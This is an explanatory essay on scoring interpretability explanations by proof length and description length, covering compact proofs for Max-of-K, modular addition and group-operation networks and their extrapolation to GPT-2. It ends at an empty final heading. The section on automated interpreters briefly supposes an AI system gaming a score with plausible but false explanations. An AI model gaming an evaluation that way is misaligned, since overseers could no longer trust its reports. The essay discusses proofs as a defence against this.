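# Can proof length and description length measure our understanding of language models?

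## What proof length and description length measure

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what algorithm a trained neural network runs by examining the numbers inside it. The results are explanations, for example that one part of the network finds the largest number in a list and another part copies it to the output. Such an explanation can be plausible and easy to remember but wrong, so researchers need a way to score it. One proposal is to turn the explanation into a mathematical proof about how well the network performs, and score it by how short the proof is and how much it establishes. Another is to count the bits needed to write the explanation down and correct its mistakes. Both proposals rest on the idea that understanding something lets you compress it, though they do not always compress the same thing.

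### The parts of a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with fixed steps and adjustable constants called weights. Training changes the weights little by little until the network does its task well. A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The context length is the maximum number of tokens the model can read at once. A forward pass is one run of the whole calculation, from a sequence of tokens to an output. The output is a score for every entry in the vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. The intermediate numbers in the calculation are called activations.

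Most current language models are transformers, which alternate two kinds of layer. An attention layer moves information between positions in the text. At each token, it computes how much weight to give that token and every earlier one, then mixes in information from them in those proportions. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies a list of numbers by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each result, such as one that turns negative numbers into zero, and multiplies by a second matrix. The loss measures how wrong the model's outputs are on average over some body of data, and training lowers it.

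### A theorem, a program and an argument

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed the proof measure in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They tried it on very small transformers, with one attention layer and no MLP layers, whose task is to output the largest of a few whole numbers. In the version they studied most closely, the input is four tokens, each a number from 0 to 63.

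Their theorems all have the same form:

E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b

M is the network, t is an input, l is the correct answer for that input, and f is a rule for scoring the output. E is the average over some distribution of inputs. In the paper's experiments, f is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and every possible input has equal weight, so the left-hand side is the network's accuracy and the theorem is that this accuracy is at least b. The same form of theorem also works with other scoring rules and distributions.

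The proof has two components. C is a computer program that takes a set of weights and returns a number. Q is a mathematical argument that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the true performance of the network with those weights. Running C on the actual network's weights gives b, and the theorem then follows from Q. Because Q holds for any weights, if someone builds C around a mistaken idea of how the network works, C still returns a valid lower bound, though a low one.

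The slides of Topos Institute's *Compact Proofs* (2024) show that the simplest possible C fits into a few lines of code. It runs the network on every possible sequence, counts the correct answers and divides by the number of sequences. This so obviously yields a valid bound that the slides leave Q as an exercise.

The full proof is Q together with a trace of C, a record of every step of the computation on these particular weights, which a sceptic could check line by line. Writing down the weights alone takes far more room than any reasonable Q, so Gross and colleagues ignore the length of Q and use the length of the trace as the length of the proof. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single additions, multiplications and the like. They accept any formal proof system in which checking time grows in proportion to the length of the proof. In some systems a short proof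 can take very long to check, and for those they would count the checking steps instead.

Proof length counts only the computation needed to check the proof. It leaves out the months a researcher spends studying the weights and the computer time used to train any tool that helps find the pattern. For example, some of the proofs split a matrix into simpler pieces. The count includes verifying that the pieces have the right properties and multiply back to the original, but not finding them. This choice makes sense if the aim is to grade the explanation, because a measure that included the search would also grade the researcher's luck and equipment. However, a good score doesn't indicate whether finding such a proof for a larger network would be practical.

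There is also a gap in rigour, because Q concerns exact real numbers while C runs on a computer that rounds. Gross and colleagues left this gap to future work and expected that existing methods could close it.

### Length against tightness

Proving a higher bound usually takes more computation. The null proof takes none, because accuracy cannot fall below zero and the vacuous bound b = 0 is therefore true of every network. The brute-force proof, the few lines of code above, computes the exact performance. For the four-number task it takes 64⁴ forward passes, about 16.8 million, and each further input token multiplies that number by 64. The tightness of a proof is its bound b divided by the true performance, so the null proof has tightness 0 and the brute-force proof has tightness 1.

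In *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*, a podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Gross, the first author, explains that running the network on half of the inputs and counting the rest as failures proves an accuracy of at least 50%, provided every answer was right. The prover may pick inputs that the network gets right, because the search for them doesn't count toward the length of the proof. The bound therefore rises linearly with the amount of computation until it reaches the true accuracy. For a network that is right 90% of the time, a perfectly tight bound takes 90% of the brute-force computation, and a bound of half the true accuracy takes 45%.

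Producing a proof on this line requires no knowledge of how the network works, so the line is the zero point of the scale. An explanation counts as understanding to the extent that a proof built on it lands above the line, with a higher bound for the same amount of computation or the same bound for less. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026), a later paper in the same body of research, keeps this definition, under which understanding should give a tighter bound than brute force for the same amount of computation.

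To land above the line, a proof has to cover many inputs with one check, whereas brute force checks each input separately. Gross's example for language models is a pair of texts that differ only in whether a certain word is capitalized. If the network processes them the same way, and the prover can show this with little computation, one case covers both texts. On this view, understanding a network largely means knowing which differences between inputs don't affect its computation.

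Any such shortcut leaves out part of the network, which the proof still has to account for. Interpretability researchers commonly use ablation to test whether an omitted part matters. They overwrite it with zeros or typical values and check whether the model still performs well. A proof's conclusion has to hold for every input it covers, so it needs a harsher test. Gross and colleagues describe their proofs as a pessimal ablation, in which the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt performance most.

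Suppose that, on some inputs, the explained part of a network gives the right answer a lead of 5 points over every rival. If the prover can show that the unexplained parts never shift the lead over any rival by more than 3 points, the answer is guaranteed to be right. If the prover can only show that the shift is at most 6 points, the proof has to count those inputs as errors, even if the real shift never exceeds 0.1. A bound can therefore be loose because the explanation omits something important, or because it omits something harmless that takes a lot of computation to prove harmless. Checking every worst-case combination would itself take a lot of computation, so Gross and colleagues look for a small set of extreme cases such that success on those implies success on the rest.

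Shortcuts also discard detail, so shorter proofs tend to have looser bounds even when more understanding went into them. Gross and colleagues found an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern reverses when several groups are pooled. More understanding went with worse bounds across all their proof strategies, but more faithful understanding went with better bounds within a class of similar proofs. It is therefore fair to compare tightness only between proofs of about the same length, and if one explanation gives the shorter proof and another the tighter bound, the measure may not rank them. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which lists the virtues of a good explanation of a network, places tightness under accuracy and proof length under simplicity. It also notes that the method can grade explanations that researchers obtained by other methods.

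### Counting bits

Description length comes from an older principle in statistics and information theory, minimum description length, according to which the best account of some data is the one that permits the shortest message. The usual formal version is the two-part code, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) presents as a problem of communication. A sender and a receiver both have a set of inputs x, and the sender wants to transmit the matching outputs y. The sender first transmits a model θ, which takes L(θ) bits, and then whatever the receiver still needs in order to recover the outputs exactly. The total is

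L(θ) − log₂ P(y | x, θ)

where P is the probability that the model gives to the actual outputs. An output with probability 1/2 costs one bit, an output with probability 1/64 costs six, and one that the model predicts with certainty costs nothing. The description length of the data is the smallest total that any choice of θ achieves.

The four-number task shows how the two parts trade off. A full table of a network's outputs has 64⁴ entries of six bits each, or about 100 million bits. The rule "output the largest number" takes perhaps a few hundred bits. If the network departs from the rule on one sequence in a thousand, the sender has to list about 16,800 exceptions. Each takes 24 bits to name the sequence and six to give its output, for a total of roughly 500,000 bits. The rule and its corrections together are about half a percent as long as the table. A more elaborate rule that also predicted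 some of the exceptions would shorten the description further if it added fewer bits to the rule than it saved on corrections.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) illustrates the same trade-off with the history of astronomy. Tycho Brahe's observations were complex data with little predictive structure, and Kepler and then Newton moved towards simple models that predict a great deal. The paper uses the term "opaque understanding" for models that predict well but are far from simple, and it includes an adjustable weight for how much one cares about simplicity. The plain two-part code can weight its two parts equally because both are in bits. A proof is scored on operations and accuracy, which have no common unit, so its score remains a pair of numbers.

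A bit count depends on the code, however. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) notes that specifying a code leaves a good deal of freedom, for instance in choosing which weights to treat as likely beforehand and so encode in fewer bits. The choice matters less within a class of universal codes, whose minimum lengths agree up to a constant that does not depend on the data. For a small network or a short explanation, that constant could still be larger than the difference one hopes to measure.

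*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) defines the description length of an explanation as the number of bits needed to send it. Its main example is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. The message consists of a list of the active features for each input, plus the decoder that turns these lists back into activations. Here the sender transmits no corrections. The reconstruction only has to fall within a set tolerance, so two explanations are comparable only if they leave about the same error.

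### Behaviour, weights and computation

The most obvious thing to compress about a network is its behaviour, the table of inputs and outputs, but Gross objects in his conversation with Filan that this describes what the network does and leaves out how it does it. For a network that always finds the largest number, "it computes the maximum" is a very short and completely accurate description. Every network with the same outputs would get the same description, whatever goes on inside.

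We could instead compress the weights like a file. We should then count bits rather than weights because, as *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* (2025) observes, a network could in principle store an entire body of text as one long string of digits in a single weight. Even when measured in bits, a short description of the weights does not necessarily make them easy to reason about. For example, a short program can generate millions of weights from one random seed. The program and seed describe the network completely, but they do not obviously help us work out how well it performs.

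The proof measure compresses a third object, the computation over all inputs. It starts from the trace of running the network on every data point and measures how much shorter a record could be while still establishing nearly the same result. Here "it computes the maximum" is the claim to be proved, and stating it does not shorten the proof. The prover still has to connect the claim to the weights, and without some account of how the weights produce the maximum, the only way to do that is to run every case.

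Compressing a network's computation can make its weights take more space to store. Gross imagines rewriting a network with many more internal units, trained so that only a few are active on any one input. The new network is a larger file, but it does much less work on each input, so the record of the whole computation can shrink. Suppose a layer of 1,000 units, all active, becomes a layer of 10,000 units with 20 active at a time. The layer has ten times as many units, but only a fiftieth as many are active on each input. This saves work as long as checking which 20 are active takes little computation.

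Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that describing one token's activations with a sparse autoencoder takes at most about L₀(B + log₂ D) bits, where L₀ is the number of active features, D is the size of the dictionary and B is the number of bits for each feature's strength. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the activations at one layer are 768 numbers, which take 5,376 bits at seven bits each. A published sparse autoencoder for that model has a dictionary of 25,000 features, of which 65 are active on a token, so the formula gives 1,405 bits. That is about a quarter as many bits, even though the dictionary is more than thirty times wider than the layer. The comparison somewhat favors the autoencoder, as Ayonrinde and colleagues acknowledge, because the autoencoder loses some of the information (it accounts for 93% of the variance). The figures also exclude the bits needed to describe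 the decoder, a number that does not grow with the amount of data.

### A target for automated interpreters

Gross told Filan that the project began as an attempt to get proofs about networks and became a way to measure explanations, largely because proofs are so hard to get. The practical reason for wanting a measure is that interpretation may have to be automated. Large models have too many parts for people to interpret by hand, and an AI system that optimises for a score will find unintended ways to raise it. In an early attempt at automation, OpenAI used one GPT model to label the neurons of another. Gross thought it was good work, but asked how much to trust that the neurons do what the labels say.

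A proof is harder to fake. An automated interpreter that offers a plausible but false explanation gets a poor bound, because the proof has to assume the worst values for the parts of the network that the explanation gets wrong. An interpreter that offers the entire network as its explanation would get the top score on a test of faithfulness alone. Here it gets a perfect bound, but its proof is as long as a brute-force one. The slides from Topos Institute make the case with a hypothetical question about whether anyone could build a trustworthy automated pipeline for explaining models if artificial general intelligence arrived tomorrow.

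However, this protection covers only what the theorem states. Filan objected that average accuracy is the wrong measure for someone worried about rare but very bad behaviour, since a network could fail disastrously on one input in a million and keep almost all of its score. Gross replied that the proofs already divide the inputs into cases and bound each one separately, so the same method works if one gives the dangerous cases a large weight or requires that there be no failures at all. He added that the resulting bounds might be much worse. The method can therefore express the stronger claim, but it remains open whether a short proof could establish it for any network of interest.

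## Proofs about small networks whose algorithm is known

Formal verification takes a lot of work even for ordinary software. Engineers have verified few large programs, and none comparable to a large transformer. Gross and colleagues therefore began with the simplest setting they could find, the task of picking the largest number in an input of K tokens, which they call Max-of-K. They wanted to see whether formal reasoning about a network's behaviour could take less computation than brute force. They concentrated on K = 4 because it is the longest input for which they could complete the brute-force proof.

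The attention layer has a single head, so it computes only one set of attention weights. The network represents each token as a list of 32 numbers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random seeds, each on 384,000 random sequences, which is less than 2.5% of the possible sequences. On average, the networks answer 99.92% of all sequences correctly.

### How the networks find the largest number

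At the last token, the network gives each of the four tokens a score. A function called softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their sum, giving weights that add up to 1. The network uses the weighted mixture of the tokens to score the 64 possible answers.

Because the network has only one layer and no MLP, a researcher can multiply its weight matrices together to get three tables of 64 by 64 numbers. The attention table (the QK circuit) gives the attention score of each token for each possible last token. The copying table (the OV circuit) gives the amount each token adds to the score of each answer when the network attends to that token. The direct table (the direct path) gives the last token's effect on the answer that bypasses attention. Two much smaller tables give the effects of a token's position.

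Gross and colleagues found a simple pattern in these tables. In the attention table, the score rises by about 1.24 each time the attended number goes up by one and hardly depends on the last token. After the exponential, each number gets about 3.4 times the weight of the number just below it. Even in a hard case, such as a sequence of one 63 and three 62s, the 63 gets about 53% of the total weight. In the copying table, the largest entry in almost every row belongs to the token itself, so the network outputs the token it attends to. Copying is unreliable only for numbers below about 7. That rarely matters, because all four numbers are that small in only about 0.01% of sequences.

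The other tables contribute little. When Gross and colleagues set the positional part of the attention scores to zero, average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

The attention table is also nearly "rank one", which means that one column of numbers multiplied by one row of numbers reproduces it almost exactly. Singular value decomposition (SVD) splits any table into a sum of such products, ordered from largest to smallest. Here the first product is about 620 times larger than the second.

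### What each fact about the algorithm saves

Gross told Filan that he first chose how long a proof could be, for example "at most the cube of the vocabulary size". That limited the number of cases, and he then looked for the way to divide the inputs that captured the most variation within that limit.

The cubic proof needs little understanding of the network. According to Gross, its only insight is that the network gets the answer by attending to a single token, and that everything else is error. In the sequence 12, 50, 31, 20, the maximum is 50, the last token is 20, and 12 and 31 are distractors. Attention takes a weighted average of the tokens' contributions, so a mixture of distractors can do no more harm than the worst one repeated. Gross and colleagues make this precise by proving that a network of this kind is correct on a sequence if it is correct on every simplified sequence with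 the same maximum, the same last token and at most one other value from the original.

This leaves roughly 64³ (262,144) combinations of three tokens to check instead of 16.8 million sequences. The prover also assumes the worst possible order of the tokens, which weakens the bound only slightly because position hardly matters. The resulting bound is 95.3% and takes about 2²⁵ operations to compute, compared with 2⁴⁷ for brute force. A brute-force prover that stopped after the same amount of computation would get a bound of about one in four million.

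To get below the cube, the prover can't check every combination of three tokens. Attention scores depend almost entirely on the size of the attended number, so the prover can group all distractors far enough below the maximum into a single case and assume the most harmful contribution any of them could make. If a distractor is too close to the maximum, the proof counts the sequence as an error. The direct table varies little with the last token, so the prover can find its worst contribution once and add that to every case, rather than check each pair of maximum and last token.

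Treating parts of the network separately gives a weaker bound, which Gross and colleagues tighten with what they call the mean+diff trick. Suppose a prover wants the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but has only enough compute to vary two of the three variables at a time. Minimising f and g separately lets y take different values in f and g, which can never happen in the network. For example, let f be −10y and let g be 10y plus a term in z that lies between −0.1 and 0.1 and averages to zero. If y runs from 0 to 63, the true minimum is −0.1, but minimising separately gives about −630. The trick moves the average of g over z into f before minimising, so the two large terms cancel and the bound is −0.1. It works well whenever g depends mostly on y, and the researchers knew from studying the tables which parts of the network behave that way.

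They also tried to avoid multiplying out the tables at all. For a nearly rank-one table, the prover can compute the main product and bound the remainder. A general bound from SVD is very pessimistic, so the "max row-diff trick" instead uses only the largest difference between two entries in the same row. This works because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change which answer scores highest.

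The 102 proof strategies are brute force, the cubic proof and 100 sub-cubic variants. The table below shows their main results, averaged over the 151 networks, with operations and unexplained dimensions rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Accuracy bound | FLOPs | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 0.9992 | 2⁴⁷ | 2³⁰ |
| Cubic | 0.953 | 2²⁵ | 2¹⁴ |
| Sub-cubic | 0.702 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
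| Sub-cubic, without mean+diff | 0.349 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank attention table | 0.675 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank attention table, SVD limit only | 0.284 | 2²² | 2¹² |
| Low-rank direct table | 0.633 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |
| Low-rank direct table, SVD limit only | 0.0000034 | 2²¹ | 2¹³ |

Going from brute force to the cubic proof cuts the computation by a factor of about four million and lowers the bound by less than five percentage points. The next step cuts the computation by a further factor of 16 but lowers the bound by 25 points. The low-rank proofs don't reduce the total any further, because most of the remaining computation goes into multiplying out the copying table, and the researchers found no efficient way to bound the table without doing that.

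The rows without the tricks show a weakness in proof length as a measure of understanding. The last two proofs in the table rest on the same claim about the network and take about the same number of operations, but one proves 63% accuracy while the other proves about three correct answers in a million (roughly 57 of 16.8 million sequences). The proofs differ in the inequality used to limit the remainder. A bad score can therefore reflect a gap in the mathematics rather than in the interpretation, though the distinction isn't always clean, since finding the right inequality often requires knowing which parts of the network barely vary.

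### How much a proof leaves unexplained

Gross and colleagues compare how much understanding goes into different proofs by counting each proof's unexplained dimensions. These are the free values that someone would still need to fill in by observation to describe the network's behaviour fully, if the proof's structural claims are right. When a proof treats part of the network as a black box, all of that part's dimensions count. For example, an unexplained function that assigns two real numbers to each of 64 tokens has 128 dimensions.

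The brute-force proof treats the network as a black box with 64⁴ inputs and 64 scores for each, or 64⁵ = 2³⁰ scores in total. The cubic proof looks up its values in three large tables and two small positional ones, which together hold 12,800 numbers. Rounded to the nearest power of two, that is the reported 2¹⁴.

Across the strategies, shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. Gross and colleagues call the correlation suggestive, which seems right. The count differs greatly between brute force, the cubic proof and the sub-cubic proofs, but the sub-cubic proofs in the table all leave between 2¹² and 2¹³ dimensions unexplained. The count also assumes the structural claims are true, so it measures how much an explanation asserts rather than how accurate it is.

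Among proofs of the same type, the bound tends to be tighter for networks that the proof's claim describes more accurately. Some of the 151 attention tables are closer to rank one than others, so the claim "this table is rank one" is more accurate for some networks. For one family of proofs that rely on this claim, the bound rises by about two percentage points for each increase of 100 in the ratio of the first product to the second, and this ratio accounts for 41% of the variation in the bound. In the larger versions of the task, it accounts for between 22% and 42%.

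Pooling all the strategies reverses this link, because the researchers used their understanding to make proofs shorter. Brute force is exact and uses no understanding, whereas a sub-cubic proof uses nearly everything they know and replaces the real network with a simplified one.

Gross and colleagues report that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insight into the Max-of-K networks, though they did learn smaller facts. For instance, replacing every row of the direct table with the average row barely changed the bound, which confirmed that the table hardly depends on the last token.

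### Longer inputs

The advantage over brute force grows quickly with input length. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 networks on longer sequences and larger vocabularies, and reused the same strategies on them. The cubic proof gives an average bound of 94.1% for five tokens, 91.4% for ten and 88.4% for twenty, and takes less than two minutes. For twenty tokens, it takes about 2²⁹ operations. They estimate that a brute-force proof would take about 2¹⁴⁸, or some 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

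These proofs can cover inputs that nobody could enumerate because the number of cases no longer multiplies by 64 with every extra token. It still grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. For ten tokens, doubling the vocabulary from 64 to 128 raised the computation required eightfold, as expected, from 2²⁸ to 2³¹. The bounds also become looser as inputs get longer. The twenty-token networks are right about 99.5% of the time, according to a sampling estimate, and the proven bound is some 11 percentage points lower. For four tokens, the gap is less than five points.

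### Modular addition and the inside of an MLP

Max-of-K networks have no MLP layers, which are a large part of every ordinary language model. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a network that has one. The network adds two numbers modulo 59, meaning that the count returns to 0 after 58. It is a one-layer transformer with fixed attention weights, so all the interesting computation happens in its MLP, which has 512 neurons. Yip and colleagues trained 151 of these networks, and each correctly added all 3,481 pairs of numbers.

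Nanda and colleagues (2023) had already found that networks trained on this task place each number on a circle and add using trigonometry. Zhong and colleagues (2023) distinguished two versions of the algorithm, which they named the clock and the pizza. Both groups described what goes into the MLP and what comes out, but they established the connection between the two only by running every input. By the standard of proof length, that counts as no understanding of the MLP.

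The pizza version works as follows. The network places a number a at the angle ka on a circle, for a handful of frequencies k. (In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, these are 12, 18, 21 and 22, in units of 1/59 of a full turn.) It then averages the points for the two inputs a and b. The average lies in a direction midway between them, at the angle k(a + b)/2. The network needs the full angle k(a + b), so the MLP has to double it. Finally, each candidate answer c gets a score proportional to

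|cos(k(a − b)/2)| · cos(k(a + b − c))

The second factor is largest when c is the correct sum, and the network adds up the scores from its different frequencies.

Yip and colleagues worked out how the MLP doubles the angle. Nearly every neuron responds to one frequency and has a preferred angle φ on the input side. On the output side its angle is almost exactly 2φ. Together, the neurons for a given frequency approximate an integral:

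∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) · cos(k(a + b − c))

The integral runs once around the circle, and the ReLU function turns negative numbers into zero. In school calculus, students approximate the area under a curve by adding up thin rectangles. Here each neuron supplies one rectangle, with its weights setting the width and its activation setting the height.

This reading makes a short proof possible. The part of the curve that they bound changes by at most 2 units of height per unit of angle, so each rectangle has an error limit that depends on its width and on where its neuron's angle falls. These limits don't depend on a, b or c, so a single pass over the neurons bounds the error for every pair of inputs and every candidate answer.

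For the four frequencies, the proved limits on the relative error are between 0.48 and 0.70. A limit of 1 would be vacuous, because replacing the integral by zero would achieve it too. Yip and colleagues measured the real errors by running the network on every input, and found them to be between 0.03 and 0.05. The proof overstates the errors by a factor of roughly 11 to 16, mainly because it adds up the errors of all the rectangles as if they had the same sign. In the network, the errors partly cancel where the rectangles are packed too densely in one place and too thinly next to it. Yip and colleagues could not find a way to account for this that takes little computation.

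The interpretation held for many of the networks, but not all. In 100 of the 151, every neuron's input frequency matched its output frequency. Those 100 networks had 358 frequencies in total, and for 82% of these the measured errors were all below 0.1. In that group, the median limit was 47% of the vacuous limit.

This result is weaker than the ones for Max-of-K because the limit applies only to the main computation inside the MLP, and no theorem covers the network's accuracy. A complete proof would also have to cover the linear part of the ReLU, the connections that bypass the MLP and several smaller terms. Yip and colleagues left these to future work.

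Yip and colleagues did learn something new about the algorithm. The pizza formula gives weak scores when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle, because its first factor is then close to zero. But the clock formula, which lacks that factor, fits the networks' actual scores better. They found that most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice the first, and that this response contributes most where the pizza formula fails. Earlier researchers, who treated the MLP as a black box, had missed this.

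### Group operations and two rival explanations

A third set of proofs tested explanations that other researchers had already published. The main example in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) is the group S₅, the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that one can combine and undo. The network receives two rearrangements, x and y, and has to output the rearrangement x⋆y that combines them. It has one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and no attention.

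*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposed that networks of this kind turn each rearrangement into a matrix, use the neurons to multiply the matrices, and convert the product back. The paper treated the trigonometric algorithm for modular addition as a special case. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same networks and proposed a different algorithm. They observed that a neuron's input weights are nearly constant over certain blocks of the group, called cosets, such as all the rearrangements that send the first object to the third place. On their account, each neuron detects whether the answer falls in a particular block.

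Wu and colleagues found structure that both accounts had left out. The matrices act on a small set of vectors by swapping them around. For the simplest such set in S₅, these are five evenly spaced vectors in four-dimensional space. Every ordered pair of vectors b and b′ from the set has at least one neuron, and together the neurons give a candidate answer z the score

−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹) b′ · ReLU[aᵀ(b − b′)]

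Here ρ turns a rearrangement into its matrix, x⁻¹ undoes x, a is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over all the pairs. If z is the right answer, x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹ leaves everything in place, so its matrix is the identity. The products of b and b′ are then largest when the two vectors are equal, and the ReLU factor is zero in exactly those cases, so the right answer avoids the largest penalties.

The formula depends on x, y and z only through the combination x⁻¹ ⋆ z ⋆ y⁻¹. So in an idealised network that follows the formula exactly, the right answer outscores the runner-up by the same margin for all 14,400 input pairs, and one forward pass is enough to measure it. The prover then puts an upper bound on how far the real network's scores can be from the idealised ones. For any input pair where the margin is larger than this bound, the real network must be right.

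Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on S₅ and used running time as a stand-in for counting operations. Brute force took 2.20 seconds on average, and their proof took 0.75 seconds. The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was near 100% for about half of the networks (at least 95% for 45 of them) and zero for most of the others.

They looked at the failures and found that many of these networks depart from the explanation. In some, the vector a varies between pairs, and in others, certain pairs are missing. They found one of these departures in 45 of the networks, and the remaining 55 had an average bound of 91.7%. The networks with an inconsistent a also had higher losses and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a poorer solution. The failed proofs thus pointed to real differences between networks that all satisfied the earlier descriptions.

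The proof built on cosets gave a bound of zero for every network. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the coset account not specifying which weights the network uses. Many choices of weights make a neuron's input close to zero when the answer lies in the right block, but some would also do so when it lies outside, which would ruin the network. The prover has to assume one of these bad choices. The matrix account instead leaves the ReLU step as a black box. Both accounts' observations about individual neurons are still correct. Wu and colleagues prove that a neuron's input weights have the structure in their own account exactly when both earlier properties hold.

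The new account also explains a puzzling result from the earlier research. Networks learn one of the matrix systems for S₅ much more often than another of the same dimension. The more common one needs five vectors, and so at least 25 neurons, while the other needs ten vectors and at least 100 neurons.

Proofs were more discriminating here than the usual experimental test. Stander and colleagues had supported the coset account with causal interventions, which change something inside the network and measure the effect on its output. Wu and colleagues repeated the interventions on a network for which the coset account can't be true, and got results in the same direction. Still, Wu and colleagues don't treat a vacuous bound as strong evidence against an explanation, because the bound also depends on how someone translates the explanation into a proof. They acknowledge that their translation of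 the coset account may have been more pessimistic than necessary.

The saving in computation was only about a factor of three, compared with several million for Max-of-K. With only two inputs, there are few cases to check, so brute force already takes little computation. These proofs are valuable because they let us compare explanations.

### What these results relied on

In all three studies, the researchers had a formula for the correct answer before they looked at the network. They used it to decide what algorithm to look for and to label every possible input. No such formula exists for the next word of a text. A theorem of the same form could bound another score, such as a language model's loss on a fixed collection of documents, but the task would no longer suggest what algorithm to look for.

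The inputs were also finite in number and equally likely. The method extends to other distributions, but Gross and colleagues note that the bound may be worse if the proof's computation goes to unlikely inputs. In ordinary text, the likely sequences are a tiny, irregular subset of the possible ones.

The architectures were also simple. Every network had only one layer that mattered, of either attention or ReLU neurons, except for modular addition, where a fixed form of attention was followed by one MLP. None had layer normalisation, which most language models use to rescale the activations before each layer, and which adds another non-linear operation that a prover must handle. Even in networks this small, small errors sometimes grew large enough in the worst case to make a bound vacuous.

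The work also took a great deal of expert labour. Yip and colleagues call their approach highly labour intensive and write that it will need automated tools to be practical. Filan, who managed Wu's research during the project on groups, had the impression that much of the effort went into tedious details about matrices and error terms. Gross agreed that this part is fiddly but thought it was the most reusable. He had feared that his methods for bounding errors in Max-of-K were specific to that task. By his account, they recurred in exactly the same form in the other two projects. If so, researchers may have to work out how to bound errors only once for each type of architecture, though they would still have to discover the algorithm each time.

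### Whether language has a counterpart to symmetry

The largest doubt about extending these results is that the tasks involve symmetry in a way that language does not seem to. Group theory is the mathematical study of symmetry, and Filan objected that it is no surprise to find symmetries in networks that learn to compute with groups.

Gross replied that the symmetry in these networks has two parts, both of which he expects to find in language. One is that some differences between inputs are irrelevant. The other is that several cases look alike, and the same differences are irrelevant in all of them. His example is synonyms, which a proof could merge in the same way as texts that differ only in capitalization. He also argued more generally that a network that performs well on inputs it has never seen must be treating them like inputs it has seen, so it must ignore some differences.

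Filan pressed Gross on modular addition, where the proof seems to approximate an integral rather than treat cases alike. Gross answered that the two are fundamentally the same. An integral around a circle has the same value wherever it starts. Considering a different answer c amounts to rotating the angles of all the neurons, which leaves the integral unchanged. All the possible answers therefore reduce to one case, and the prover only has to show that a single approximate integral is positive.

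This is a convincing account of why the proofs about small networks are short. The argument from generalisation is less conclusive about language. It implies that a network shares some of its processing between inputs, but not that anyone can describe the sharing briefly or limit the exceptions in a short proof. In the group networks, one rule relates every pair of inputs to every other pair, whereas synonyms come in small clusters and are interchangeable only in some contexts. A big sister, for example, is not the same as a large sister. A prover would have to show when one synonym can replace another and how much the replacement can change the output.

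Merging synonyms would also probably not reduce the number of cases enough on its own. Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 words and every word has one perfect synonym. Merging each pair leaves 25,000 words, which reduces the number of possible ten-token texts from about 10⁴⁷ to about 10⁴⁴, still far too many to check. The large reduction in Max-of-K came from ignoring irrelevant tokens. Once the prover knew that three tokens were enough to settle each case, the number of cases no longer grew exponentially with the length of the input. A proof about a language model would need a similar reduction, but which tokens matter in language depends on the rest of the text. For example, a single "not" can change the meaning of a paragraph or make no difference to the next word.

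The networks trained on groups give another reason for caution. Their task is perfectly symmetric, yet Wu and colleagues could confirm the corresponding symmetry in only about half of them. Even when a task has an exact regularity, a trained network may not use it in a form that a prover can exploit. Gross presented his view to Filan as an expectation. He thought non-linear steps would need different treatment from the rest of a network, and his project to look for such patterns in language models was then four weeks old.

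## How checking cost and worst-case error grow with size

Gross and colleagues give the computation needed to check each Max-of-K proof as a formula in the vocabulary size v, the context length k, and the width d, which is how many numbers the network uses to represent a token. The formulas leave out constant factors, but they show how quickly the computation grows. If we put in the dimensions of a real language model, we can see which terms would become impractically large.

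### GPT-2's dimensions in the Max-of-K formulas

GPT-2 small, the smallest GPT-2 model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens and a context length of 1,024 tokens. A brute-force proof over all full-length inputs would have to cover 50,257¹⁰²⁴ sequences, or about 10⁴⁸¹⁴, which is too many even for much faster computers.

The number of steps needed to check the cubic proof grows as v³k². The v³ comes from the three tokens that define each case. One factor of k comes from the number of copies of the distractor, and the other from computing a softmax over k positions. With GPT-2's dimensions, this is about 1.3 × 10²⁰ steps. For the sub-cubic proof, the number of steps grows as v²k² + v²d, which is about 3 × 10¹⁵ with the same dimensions.

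These totals are arithmetic extrapolations, and nobody has run such a proof. They are also too low, because the operation counts reported for the four-number task are roughly ten times what the formulas give. Even with that correction, the cubic proof would take less than 1% of the computation used to train GPT-3, based on the training estimate that Gross and colleagues use for comparison. Doubling the context length would quadruple the cubic proof's computation but square the number of sequences that brute force has to cover.

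The formulas hold only for a one-layer attention model that picks the largest number, because no rule guarantees that three tokens settle each case of next-word prediction. GPT-2 small also has twelve layers, each with twelve attention heads and an MLP. The formulas give only the length of a proof, so a proof of this length about a 1,024-token input could still have a vacuous bound. But the example shows that a large vocabulary is not a barrier in itself. If someone could reduce a language model's behaviour to cases involving two or three tokens each, existing computers could check all the cases for a vocabulary of 50,000.

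### Counting against a finite dataset

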